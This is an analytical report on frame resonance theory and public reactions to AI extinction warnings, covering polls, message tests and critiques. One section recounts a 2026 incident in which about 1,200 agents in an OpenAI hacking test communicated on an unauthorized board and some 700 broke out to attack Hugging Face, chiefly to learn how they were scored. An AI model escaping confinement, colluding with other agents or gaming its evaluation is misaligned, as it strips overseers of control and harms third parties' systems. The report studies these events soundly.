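# Frame resonance and public reactions to AI extinction warnings

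## What frame resonance is and how it is judged

Frame resonance is how effective a frame is with its audience. A frame is a way of presenting an issue that conveys what is going on and what matters about it. The idea comes from the sociology of social movements, where researchers use it to explain why some campaign messages win people over while others, about problems that may be just as serious, do not. It also applies to warnings about artificial intelligence. Some scientists and executives warn that AI could cause human extinction, most prominently in the one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, released in May 2023. Other campaigners warn about more immediate dangers, such as lost jobs and harm to children.

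Whether an AI extinction warning works depends on the intended outcome. People can agree with the warning, rank the issue above their other concerns, or act on it, and many people agree without doing either of the other two.

Later writers on resonance usually start from the account in Benford and Snow's *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (2000), which reviewed a fast-growing field. By their count, *Sociological Abstracts* listed one item linking framing to movements in 1986 and 43 in 1998.

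### Frames and what movements do with them

The word "frame" comes from the sociologist Erving Goffman, whose *Frame Analysis* (1974) described frames as "schemata of interpretation" with which people "locate, perceive, identify, and label" what happens around them. Everyone uses frames constantly. Passers-by may see a man lying on a pavement as a drunk, a patient or a protester, and how they see him affects which details they look for and what they do next.

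A collective action frame is a frame that a movement builds to win support and prompt action. Everyone simplifies the world, but activists do so to attract recruits, gain bystanders' sympathy and discourage opponents. Benford and Snow distinguish such frames from ideology, which they take to be a broad and lasting set of beliefs. When activists frame an issue, they emphasize, extend or argue against parts of an ideology. Members of a movement arrive at a collective action frame by negotiating with one another, so it is more than an attitude that many people happen to share.

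Building such a frame involves three tasks. Diagnostic framing names the problem and who or what is to blame. Prognostic framing proposes a remedy and a plan for achieving it. Motivational framing gives people a reason to take part. Snow and Benford set out this scheme in a 1988 chapter, "Ideology, Frame Resonance, and Participant Mobilization", building on John Wilson's 1973 textbook. Pamela Oliver points out in *Soc 924*, an annotated course reading list, that later scholars cite the chapter for the idea rather than the textbook.

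Each task can go wrong on its own, as Benford and Snow's examples show. Dutch farmers in one survey blamed the European Union for their troubles but directed their anger at the Dutch government, or at politics in general. American opponents of the death penalty agreed on the problem but split over the remedy, with one wing seeking abolition and the other concentrating on saving its clients one at a time. Motivation can go wrong when reasons to act undercut one another, as they did in the American nuclear disarmament movement.

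The tasks serve two purposes, which the social psychologist Bert Klandermans distinguished in 1984. Consensus mobilization wins people's agreement, and action mobilization gets those who agree to act, which Benford and Snow call moving them "from the balcony to the barricades". Benford and Snow don't apply this distinction strictly when they discuss resonance. Four of their six predictions are about how likely people are to mobilize, and the other two are only about how credible or appealing a message is.

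### The six factors and the Chinese students of 1989

Short summaries of the theory often list four criteria of resonance, but Benford and Snow's review lists six factors in two groups. Credibility covers frame consistency, empirical credibility and the standing of the speaker. Salience covers centrality, experiential commensurability and narrative fidelity. (Pollsters use "salience" to mean how high a problem ranks among the public's worries, which is better called issue priority.) The count of four may come from the 1988 chapter, which Benford and Snow credit for empirical credibility and the three salience factors but do not cite for consistency or the speaker's standing.

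The Chinese democracy movement of 1989 began in April with a few hundred students in Beijing, after the death of the reformist former party leader Hu Yaobang. Millions of citizens joined within weeks, and the movement ended when the army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square on June 4. *Mobilization Processes and the 1989 Chinese Democracy Movement* (Zuo and Benford, 1995) draws partly on first-hand observation. Jiping Zuo was in Beijing from May until late June and talked with about 25 participants, bystanders and sympathizers. She later interviewed twelve people who had emigrated to the United States, most of them active participants.

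Frame consistency is the fit among a movement's beliefs, claims and actions. A movement can be inconsistent by making contradictory claims or by acting against what it preaches, and the more obvious the contradiction, the less its frame should resonate. In China in 1989, citizens saw students who professed self-sacrifice go on hunger strike, while officials who promised reform looked after their own families' businesses. Operation Rescue, an American anti-abortion group, professed nonviolence but used tactics that broke with the nonviolent tradition, which hurt its prospects of wider support. Benford and Snow acknowledge that researchers had paid little attention to frame consistency.

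A claim has empirical credibility if its audience can see events in the world as evidence for it. Benford and Snow explicitly set aside whether the claim is true. They ask whether there is something to point to, and whether people find it believable as a sign of what the movement alleges. Their extreme example is Heaven's Gate, the sect whose members killed themselves in the belief that a spacecraft trailing a comet would carry them to heaven. The claim had empirical credibility for them but for hardly anyone else. A frame should appeal to more people when it has more pieces of evidence and when people in that culture find them more believable.

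The students of 1989 had plenty of evidence to point to. Beijing residents told Zuo of high officials who placed their children in important jobs, and farmers had paid black-market prices for fertilizer that turned out to be fake. Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms in the Soviet Union were evidence that a communist state could change, which supported the students' remedy more than their diagnosis. A warning about something that has never happened is at a disadvantage on this factor, however sound its reasoning, because the people who issue it have no past cases to point to, only signs.

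The last part of credibility is the speaker's standing. A message should seem more plausible when the audience sees more status or expertise in the person or organization delivering it. For this reason, peace groups enlisted former members of the defense establishment, among them Admiral Eugene Carroll and Daniel Ellsberg, to speak at their rallies. Benford and Snow do not apply this factor to the 1989 Chinese student movement, but Zuo and Benford's material fits it. Chinese students and intellectuals had long served as "the conscience of the nation", and official propaganda had portrayed students as young, innocent and brave, which made it awkward for officials to call them conspirators.

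Centrality is how important the frame's values and beliefs are in the audience's lives. People roughly rank their values, and a movement that appeals to the highest-ranked ones should mobilize more people. In 2000 this prediction had some indirect support, for instance from conservative Protestants' campaigns against pornography, but nobody had directly tested centrality's relative weight. The Chinese evidence is also indirect. The students expressed patriotism and devotion to the community throughout their speeches and gestures, but nobody measured how highly Beijing's residents ranked these values.

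Experiential commensurability is how well a frame fits the audience's everyday experience. A frame that seems abstract or distant should attract fewer people. The students' first slogans attacked bureaucracy and demanded democracy and a free press. They then put more emphasis on corruption, inflation and profiteering by officials, which they judged closer to ordinary people's lives. Inflation had reached 18.5 percent in 1988. A college teacher lived on a fixed salary of about 150 yuan a month, while someone in private business could make 1,000 or more. In a handbill for soldiers, students asked why a soldier's daily stipend was still 1.65 yuan.

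Experience can also count against a movement. Many Czech women were cool toward feminism in the 1990s because paid work under state socialism had meant exhaustion and a double load of duties. Experience is hard to separate from empirical credibility, and Zuo and Benford remark that the two tend to go together. For example, a trader who has had to bribe an official has both experienced corruption and seen evidence of it.

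Narrative fidelity is how well the frame fits the stories and assumptions of the audience's culture. A closer fit should again make mobilization more likely. The students took great care over this fit because the state was promoting a counterframe, a rival frame meant to discredit theirs. The *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, called the protests "turmoil" and a conspiracy. The students drew on Confucian, communist and nationalist traditions. On the day of Hu's funeral, their representatives knelt on the steps of the Great Hall of the People with petitions above their heads, as subjects once did before an emperor. Students carried a banner supporting the party's "correct leadership" and did not ask for more political parties. They also rallied on the seventieth anniversary of a patriotic student movement that the party honored.

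### Circularity, failed frames and ambiguity

The explanation of the 1989 case may be circular, because the movement's rapid growth is both the evidence that its frames resonated and the outcome that resonance is meant to explain. Zuo and Benford do have evidence besides the turnout, including wall posters and a professor of medicine who said that the students' claims matched what the professor had wanted to tell the government. (Zuo reconstructed some of her notes from memory, because she left her journal in China for fear of a search.) Zuo and Benford also argue that a leadership split between reformers and hard-liners, slow repression, and the many foreign journalists in the city contributed to the growth but do not suffice to explain it. That may be right, but the authorities had crushed earlier student protests before they could spread, and it is hard to say how much the framing added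 without comparing the frames of 1989 with those of the earlier protests.

Benford (1997), one of the theory's founders, wrote in *An Insider's Critique of the Social Movement Framing Perspective* that researchers "work backward from successful mobilization" to the activists' framing and then declare the framing to be its cause. He conceded that the field had failed to demonstrate that collective action frames affect mobilization. It lacked studies of unsuccessful framing and had essentially no operational definitions, meaning instructions precise enough for different researchers to measure the same thing. It did have a very long catalogue of frames, from "killer drunk" to "soft paths".

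Three years later, Benford and Snow still described the study of Czech feminism as one of the few on a failed framing attempt. They also cite a study that poses a bigger problem for the theory. Valocchi found that the "rights" frame won out within the American civil rights movement because of who controlled the funding, whom political elites favored and whom they repressed, not because of cultural resonance. If a frame can prevail for such reasons, its success is poor evidence that it resonated.

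Another doubt is whether frames need to be clear and coherent to resonate. Polletta and Chen, in *Narrative and Social Movements*, call the usual claims that they do "more asserted than empirically tested". Stories persuade without meeting that standard, since good storytellers leave gaps, hint, and let listeners draw the moral. In experiments by Green and Brock, readers absorbed in a story noticed fewer false notes and tended to report beliefs in line with it. Other researchers found that a story has no effect if its message is too explicit.

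The objection applies to only part of the theory. Ambiguity is different from contradiction, and these experiments provide no evidence that an audience will forgive a movement for doing the opposite of what it preaches. Polletta and Chen also hold that stories too far from the familiar may seem unbelievable or strange, which in effect supports narrative fidelity.

The list of six does not include feelings. Giorgi (2017), in *The Mind and Heart of Resonance*, separates cognitive resonance, based on appeals to beliefs and understandings, from emotional resonance, based on appeals to feelings, passions and aspirations. Sociologists have not settled the matter since. *The revival of “resonance” in cultural sociology* (2025) reassesses the concept's strengths and limitations across several schools of thought.

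### Measuring the message and the response separately

Researchers can avoid this circularity by recording what organizers put forward separately from what people took up, then comparing the two. Ketelaars, in *What Strikes the Responsive Chord?* (2016), did this for 29 street demonstrations in Belgium, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom between 2009 and 2012. She and two colleagues broke the organizers' platform texts into 583 components, each a single claim about the problem, the remedy or the culprit. In a postal survey, demonstrators answered three open questions about why they had taken part, who or what was to blame, and what should be done. About 30 percent of more than 20,000 questionnaires came back, and 5,495 people answered all three questions. Coders then checked which of the organizers' claims each person had repeated, even if the wording differed. The more respondents mentioned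 a component, the higher its resonance.

She estimates that an average of 13 percent of respondents mentioned claims about daily life, such as "Students shouldn't have to pay more to study", compared with 7 percent for abstract or technical claims. It is safer to call this effect moderate than to say that mentions nearly doubled, because the ratio in her regression is only about 1.4. How specifically organizers assigned blame made a larger difference. When they named a specific person, party or organization, 35 percent of respondents repeated the accusation, compared with 22 percent when they blamed a general group such as "banks" and 13 percent when they blamed an abstract cause such as "the economic system".

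The daily-life result directly tests experiential commensurability. Specific blame is not one of the six factors, but it bears on whether a clearly defined adversary helps, which Polletta and Chen had listed as unknown. Such an adversary apparently does help among people who turned out to protest.

Organizers cannot always draw on daily life. It was the subject of 61 percent of the diagnoses and remedies in anti-austerity platforms, compared with 18 percent in environmental ones. Environmental demonstrators echoed their organizers less than anti-austerity demonstrators did, but for diagnoses and remedies that difference disappeared once Ketelaars took the qualities of the frames into account. Across the platforms, 15 percent of the components did not appear in any respondent's answers, and about half of what the demonstrators wrote had no counterpart in the platforms.

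Ketelaars illustrates her results with two Dutch student protests, held eight months apart by the same main organizers against the same education cuts. In Amsterdam the organizers talked mostly about the knowledge economy. In The Hague they said more about students' own lives and named a responsible politician, State Secretary Halbe Zijlstra. On average, 12.5 percent of respondents in The Hague mentioned a given component, compared with 8.7 percent in Amsterdam.

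Platform length might account for much of the gap, which weakens this comparison. The Amsterdam platform had 30 components and the one in The Hague had 18, and in Ketelaars's regression longer platforms get fewer mentions per component. The combined figures for both protests are better evidence. Claims about education as the motor of the economy drew 3.2 percent on average, compared with 11.4 percent for all other claims.

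The study only partly avoids this circularity. It surveyed people who attended relatively successful demonstrations, so it left out failed campaigns and people who stayed home. Because Ketelaars surveyed participants only once, she could not tell whether they had adopted the organizers' view or already held it. Marchers may also have agreed with claims they did not think to write down, so her measure is closer to which parts of a message sympathetic people think of first than to which parts they accept.

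She also could not test whether resonance leads to action, because her sample included only people who had taken part. De Vydt and Ketelaars (2020) studied that question among sympathizers in *Linking consensus to action*. They noted that most earlier researchers had simply assumed that people who share a movement's frame are more likely to protest.

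## Credibility: why people believe or doubt the extinction warning

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* on May 30, 2023. CAIS sought agreement and did not ask anyone to act. The signatories declare that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. In a short preamble, CAIS explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to show how many experts shared this concern.

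The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor. The heads of three leading AI companies also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bill Gates, the congressman Ted Lieu and Angela Kane, a former United Nations disarmament chief, signed too. Meta's leaders did not sign, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

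The one-sentence warning leaves out how AI would cause extinction, who would be to blame and what anyone should do about it. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) objected in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that "risk from AI" suggests a machine acting on its own and omits people who use AI recklessly or maliciously. *The real reason companies are warning*, in The Independent, objected that the comparison with pandemics makes the danger look like a natural event, such as the mutation of a virus, when developers choose what to build.

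Leaving these things out probably helped CAIS collect signatures, since the chief executives of AI companies were unlikely to sign a sentence blaming those companies. It may also have made the message less memorable. The European demonstrators Ketelaars surveyed repeated accusations against a named target far more often than complaints about an abstract cause. CAIS director Dan Hendrycks was a little more specific in the press release, where he called for guardrails, new institutions and the kind of international cooperation that had reduced the risk of nuclear war.

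### Agreement without much worry

Three days after the release, the American think tank Rethink Priorities began a two-day poll of US adults. It recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and adjusted the 2,407 usable responses to match the adult population. It estimated that 59 percent of Americans agreed with the statement and 26 percent disagreed. It also estimated that 58 percent supported the statement and 22 percent opposed it. People aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to disagree, though a majority of them supported the statement.

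An estimated 68 percent of these people worried "only a little bit" or less in their daily lives about AI's negative effects, compared with 71 percent in April, before the statement came out.

Rethink Priorities also asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 15 percent, but the most common was about 1 percent, and 13 percent of people saw no chance. A minority who gave very high numbers pulled the mean up to 26 percent. People who answered 1 percent could still agree with the statement without contradicting themselves, because even a small chance of extinction might deserve to be a global priority.

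The 15 percent figure probably depends on how the question was asked. In April, Rethink Priorities had offered verbal answers instead of asking for a number, and it estimated that 66 percent of Americans thought extinction "not at all likely". News coverage may have changed some minds between the surveys, but worry barely changed, so the new question format more likely explains the difference. Rethink Priorities warned that respondents may not fully grasp what their probabilities imply, and that people who agree with the statement may not support specific policies.

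### Reasons for disagreeing

For a follow-up, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities asked a new sample of 1,101 Americans to explain their answers in their own words. Two researchers coded the comments of the 342 who disagreed, and a comment could count toward several themes. Rethink Priorities did not use resonance theory, so the right-hand column below is this report's interpretation.

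| Reason given | Share of those who disagreed | Closest resonance factor |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | Centrality, in part |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | Empirical credibility |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | Empirical credibility and experiential commensurability |
| Humans will control AI | 8.8% | Narrative fidelity |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | No clear match |
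| AI is not capable of harm | 5.0% | Empirical credibility |
| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% | Narrative fidelity |

The most common reason is the hardest to classify. Some people who gave it cared more about another cause, often climate change, which CAIS had not mentioned. That fits centrality, and it may help explain why 43.3 percent of the younger half gave this reason, compared with 27.8 percent of the older half. Others objected to the comparison. "It's not nuclear war bad," one wrote. Rethink Priorities pointed out that people who reject the comparison might still support action to reduce the risk.

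People who said "not yet" thought the available evidence counted against the warning, and they often judged future AI by the products they knew. One could not get Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to transcribe text messages reliably. Another had written a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and observed that 39 years had passed.

The belief that humans will stay in control fits under narrative fidelity because it rests on the familiar assumption that a machine does only what its programmer tells it to. It could also fit under empirical credibility, since one respondent took chatbots' filtering of illegal and sexual content as clear evidence that companies control their systems.

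The science-fiction objection fits poorly with Benford and Snow's prediction that matching a familiar story should help a warning. The extinction warning closely matches a story that almost everyone knows, but they know it from films, so the resemblance can count as a reason to dismiss the warning. Only about ten people raised this objection.

All of these percentages come from a small sample that Rethink Priorities did not weight to match the population. People also may not know why they disagree, and may come up with a reason only when asked. None of the themes concerns the signatories' motives, although several published critics of the statement questioned those motives. This is perhaps because the survey question was about the statement, not who had signed it. For the same reason, the 59 percent agreement in the earlier poll does not show how much the famous names helped.

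### Experts and insiders

There is good reason to expect the signatories' names to make the warning more persuasive. Benford and Snow cite experiments going back to 1951 in which speakers whom the audience considered credible were generally more persuasive. They also mention that peace activists advertised their organizations' credentials during the Persian Gulf War. In its press release, CAIS likewise listed signatories who wrote standard textbooks, three Turing Award winners and the two most cited computer scientists, and said it had verified signatures by email or personal contact.

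Admiral Carroll and Daniel Ellsberg, former defense officials who spoke for the peace movement, had left the institutions they were warning about. Signatories such as Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were still running theirs, which gave them more current knowledge but also a financial stake in how the public saw their products.

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team that works on keeping AI systems in line with human intentions, then backed Coxon, writing "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and putting the odds within the next decade above 10 percent.

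Many people took Hubinger's post as either a public-relations blunder or deliberate fear marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. Hubinger has obvious expertise, so the skeptics doubted the motive. View counts measure attention rather than belief. However, Axios also found that many people outside the industry heard the warnings as a plain safety alarm, as they would if Boeing's head of safety gave the next generation of aircraft a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe.

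### Warning about a technology while building it

Executives who warn of extinction but keep building AI can be accused of inconsistency. Lazar and colleagues argued that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centers at once and hand everything over to national governments. If the signatories thought the danger was further off, as Lazar and colleagues suspected most did, then the harms AI was already causing should come first.

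The second half of this argument is weaker than the first. A distant danger can still need early preparation, and Hendrycks had made that point in the press release by recalling how little attention the public paid to pandemics before COVID-19. Executives can answer the first half by saying that less careful rivals would carry on without them. OpenAI's founders gave a similar reason when they said they hoped to make AI safer by building it themselves.

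The executives' position is coherent only with an extra argument about competitors, and frame consistency depends on what an audience perceives. The Beijing students who went on hunger strike in 1989 didn't need such an argument to appear consistent.

Critics have suggested that the warning serves the AI industry's interests. An article in The Independent called the CAIS statement "a reverse marketing campaign" because saying that a product could end the world makes it sound very powerful. Lazar and colleagues added that the regulations industry leaders were proposing would further cement their power.

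Other critics worry more that extinction warnings distract from the harms AI already causes. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and discrimination in housing and health care. They accused corporate labs of using pseudoscientific reports to "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". They also argued that language models cannot reason, which is hard to reconcile with what OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

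AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* goes furthest, comparing AI executives to tobacco executives. Its main example is Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, who repeated the statement's wording in September 2023, praised voluntary rules for American companies moments later, and within months pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. That sequence is suggestive, but it does not show that the talk of extinction caused her to push for a weaker Act. The article also wrongly says that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic published the statement. They signed it, but a nonprofit organized it.

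The charge that extinction warnings are hype can mean that AI executives invented the danger or that they exploit it. The first version is wrong, because researchers were writing about the danger years before the executives' companies existed, as AI researcher Katja Grace argues in *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*. One reader agreed that executives had not invented the danger but could not rule out that they were using the fear of it.

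Defenders of the warning also argue that it is credible because it runs against the speakers' interests. A public that believed AI could kill everyone might demand that governments shut down the industry, which would cost the companies far more than rules about bias. They add that if fear sold AI products, Meta's leaders should have been eager to sign the warning, but they did not sign it.

The strength of this argument depends on who is speaking. It is strong for academics with no shares in AI companies, and stronger still for employees who give something up, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, who was prepared to lose millions of dollars in OpenAI equity to speak freely. It is weak for chief executives, because the warning harms their interests only if a government acts on it, and until then they can enjoy a reputation for being powerful and responsible.

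A speaker's sincerity does not determine whether a warning is true. For that reason, *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, urges readers to ignore executives' schemes and examine the technology. This is good advice for those who can follow it, but most people cannot and have to judge the warning partly by who delivers it.

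### CAIS turns on a signatory

In November 2026, CAIS itself accused Anthropic of inconsistency. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a company that was built around the fear that AI could end humanity and was now losing the allies who had helped create it. On November 18, a day before Anthropic's shares began trading, CAIS released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories declare that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They object that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself and could escape human control, "yet races to build it first".

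CAIS backed this up with specific accusations, which *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes. CAIS said that Anthropic was presenting self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, had in February dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. All three are charges of inconsistency in Benford and Snow's sense.

Hendrycks, the law professor Laurence Tribe, the environmentalist Bill McKibben and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of the AI company xAI, signed both this statement and the 2023 one. Dario and Daniela Amodei, who signed the 2023 statement, lead the company condemned in this one.

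Unlike the old statement, the new one names a culprit. It does not mention extinction, which probably made it easier to sign for people who do not sympathize with that warning, such as Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. The new statement could strengthen or weaken the extinction frame. Readers might conclude that the danger is real and Anthropic is hypocritical, or that talk of danger was only ever branding. The list of signatories does not show which conclusion the wider public drew.

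### The break-in at Hugging Face

In 2023 the people who issued the warning had no AI disaster to cite, so they relied on analogies with the atomic bomb and COVID-19. Many critics used the same analogies to argue against them. By the fall of 2026 those who issued the warning could cite an event that involved AI.

That July, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer without step-by-step instructions) broke out of a test of their hacking skills at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three outside researchers investigated at OpenAI for a total of six days and reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were exchanging messages on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined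 the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scoring them.

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) compares recent incidents to the rogue agents that some people fear could lead to doomsday. Experts disagreed about what the break-in meant. In NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, the security researcher Colin Shea-Blymyer said it showed the highest level of autonomy yet seen in hacking by a language model. The social scientist Hannes Cools said that "it is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards", as OpenAI had done for the test.

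Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, told an interviewer that basic engineering precautions would have prevented the incident. In remarks published by her employer, the AI Now Institute, she called the story of rogue machines a "convenient framing" that excuses OpenAI while advertising its models as unstoppable, which would make even the evidence for the extinction warning a form of hype.

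Shea-Blymyer later described some of the details less dramatically. When OpenAI disclosed that the agents had also reached credentials for four accounts on other services, he said that in several cases "the front door was left open", according to The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*.

Negligence and autonomy are compatible explanations. OpenAI weakened the safeguards and instructed the agents to practice attacks, but by its own account no human directed them out of the test environment. Cools's further claim that the system simply followed its instructions is hard to maintain after METR's findings about the message board. Accounts that emphasize autonomy can also overstate it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote a very popular account of "secret AI civilizations" rising and falling inside OpenAI. *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously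 misleading account* (Marcus, 2026) endorsed the neuroscientist Anil Seth's complaint that this language was misleading, although Seth agreed that the agents had done "unexpectedly bad things" and that testing had to improve.

The July break-in is evidence for one step in the argument for extinction risk, that capable agents can escape confinement and work together toward goals nobody gave them. It did not test the later steps, that such agents could take control irreversibly and that this would kill everyone. The agents were trying to get a better score, Hugging Face and OpenAI contained the intrusion, and the damage they disclosed was limited. Joshua Saxe, a co-founder of a security start-up, still told Scientific American that people would come to see the incident as "an inflection point in AI safety", because failures in testing could now harm real systems.

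The break-in bears most directly on two objections that Americans raised in 2023, "not yet" and the belief that AI does only what people program it to do. It does much less to answer the most common objection, because someone can accept that AI agents have become dangerous and still think that climate change or war matters more.

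## Salience: how extinction compares with jobs, children and other concerns

Centrality is the importance of a frame's values in the audience's lives. A warning about human extinction should do well on centrality because almost everyone wants to survive, but 36 percent of the Americans who disagreed with the CAIS statement said other priorities mattered more. Warnings about jobs and children also appeal to values nearly everyone holds, and they concern parts of life that people deal with every day.

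### Where AI ranks and what people connect it with

The Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025. Respondents ranked the use of AI as a lesser problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) uses the same survey to argue that people care about AI because of how it affects things they already value. Sixty percent of respondents worried about AI's effect on human relationships, and 57 percent about its effect on jobs. Among parents, 69 percent worried that their children might develop a romantic relationship with an AI, and 52 percent that they might befriend one.

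AI's low rank reflects its priority as an issue and is weak evidence about centrality. For example, a mother can put AI near the bottom of a list of national problems and still care more about her daughter than about anything on it.

The Swedish think tank Futurion (2026) found a similar pattern in a follow-up with Seismic. Swedes saw war and terrorism, along with crime and violence, as society's biggest problems, and they expected AI to make both worse. They were most pessimistic about AI's effects on disinformation and unemployment.

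Audiences also differ in what they value. Seismic's analysts sorted respondents into twenty groups and identified several that are concerned about AI and tend to take civic action. Tech-Positive Urbanites worry most about their own jobs and finances. World Guardians feel more secure in their jobs but are almost twice as likely as other people to worry that AI will make life harder for future generations, and 57 percent worry about AI making decisions in war. The extinction frame probably fits World Guardians' concerns better.

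Public First, a British research firm, polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years. That placed it ahead of immigration and energy security, according to GZERO Media (2026). AI may have risen in the rankings since 2025, but the two surveys used different questions in different sets of countries, so they do not measure a trend. People who named AI development may have been thinking of layoffs, extinction or something else.

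Sources disagree about whether concern about losing control of AI has fallen. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites Seismic as evidence that it fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the same Seismic report as one of several polls that put concern at around 60 percent, and they describe the level as steady. Seismic did its fieldwork in a single month, so the 67 percent presumably comes from someone else's earlier poll, and a change in question wording could explain much of the apparent fall.

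### Everyday experience and its limits

The clearest advantage of warnings about jobs and children over warnings about extinction is experiential commensurability, or fit with everyday experience, since nobody has lived through a takeover by superintelligent machines. In Seismic's survey, 60 percent of students feared that they would struggle to find work in a world with AI. People in Seismic's focus groups often talked about respect and about how easily an employer could replace them.

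A threat to civilization can still feel close if people have experienced something like it. Trippenbach and colleagues cite *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that affected American opinion. Many viewers had lived through the Second World War, and schools had taught the rest about Hiroshima. If that explanation is right, a smaller disaster can make a larger one feel close. The Hugging Face break-in might eventually do this for AI, although it affected few people's daily lives.

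Google searches also suggest that people respond more to individual tragedies than to warnings of extinction. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked at a low level when CAIS released its statement, and the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 had little effect on them. Searches for "AI suicide" rose far higher in August 2025, during coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian whose death led to a lawsuit over a chatbot's role. Searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that search data are only a rough guide, because news coverage drives searches and curiosity does not always last.

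Ketelaars's study of European demonstrators likewise found that everyday claims resonated more than abstract ones. But bringing a problem close to someone's life can make it seem like a private matter. People in Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups cared deeply about their jobs but rarely linked the threat to those jobs with politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position.

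*The As-If Machine* (2026) describes a related problem in experiments about cuts to science funding rather than AI risk, in which AI wrote personalized scenarios about the policy's consequences. Among the comments that the researchers classed as failures, 13 percent came from people who had focused on a personal predicament and lost sight of the policy. A campaign about jobs could fail in the same way if people focus on being laid off and forget the law it was meant to build support for.

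### The message test of October 2025

Trippenbach and colleagues directly compared messages about extinction with other frames to see which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. On October 20 and 21, 2025, they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They kept the messages similar in length and weighted the results by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote.

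Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages, chosen at random, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. On average, a respondent saw each message about three times.

This method is called best-worst scaling, or MaxDiff. In an invented example, 100 people each see the same four messages for a campaign to clean up a river. The simplest score for each message is the number of "most compelling" choices minus the number of "least compelling" ones.

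| Invented message | Most compelling | Least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The river makes our drinking water unsafe | 45 | 5 | +40 |
| Children get sick after swimming | 35 | 10 | +25 |
| The fish are dying | 12 | 30 | −18 |
| Tourists are staying away | 8 | 55 | −47 |

Forcing people to choose between messages avoids a problem with ratings, which is that many people rate everything highly. But the scores always add up to zero, so some message has to come out negative. The tourism message could score −47 whether it would persuade 90 of the 100 people to support a cleanup or none of them.

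In the real test, jobs came first and children second. Weapons of mass destruction came third, with engagement that Trippenbach and colleagues call modest. Respondents were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk had the lowest average of all.

The three messages about children performed more evenly than those on any other theme, which suggests that the subject mattered more than the wording. The theme did especially well among women and people over 65, and people without children ranked it second. This is the study's best evidence for centrality, since it shows that concern for children extends well beyond parents.

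One mental health message scored badly enough to lower its theme's average. It was a story about an AI that was "a good therapist" until it made the speaker doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme averages zero, meaning respondents picked the other two as best and worst about equally often. Existential risk also had only three messages, so better wording might improve its score, though probably not enough to match jobs. A message's theme generally mattered more than its persuasive tactic.

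The abstract overstates the result by calling existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". That theme came last or second to last in most groups but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

### Three explanations that the test did not examine

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why extinction messages are weak. First, people avoid reminders of their own death. According to terror management theory, such reminders make people defend the beliefs they already hold, so they may notice a bold warning and then dismiss it. Second, people underestimate exponential growth, which makes it hard to believe that AI could improve itself very quickly. Third, people engage more with information they can relate to themselves, and they cannot do this with an AI takeover.

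Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred all three mechanisms from research on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms affect reactions to AI warnings. The message test recorded which messages people preferred but not their reasons.

Some of the results don't fit the explanations well. Weapons of mass destruction also bring mass death to mind, yet that theme came third. The surge in searches about suicide is hard to reconcile with a general reluctance to think about death, although people may react differently to someone else's death than to their own.

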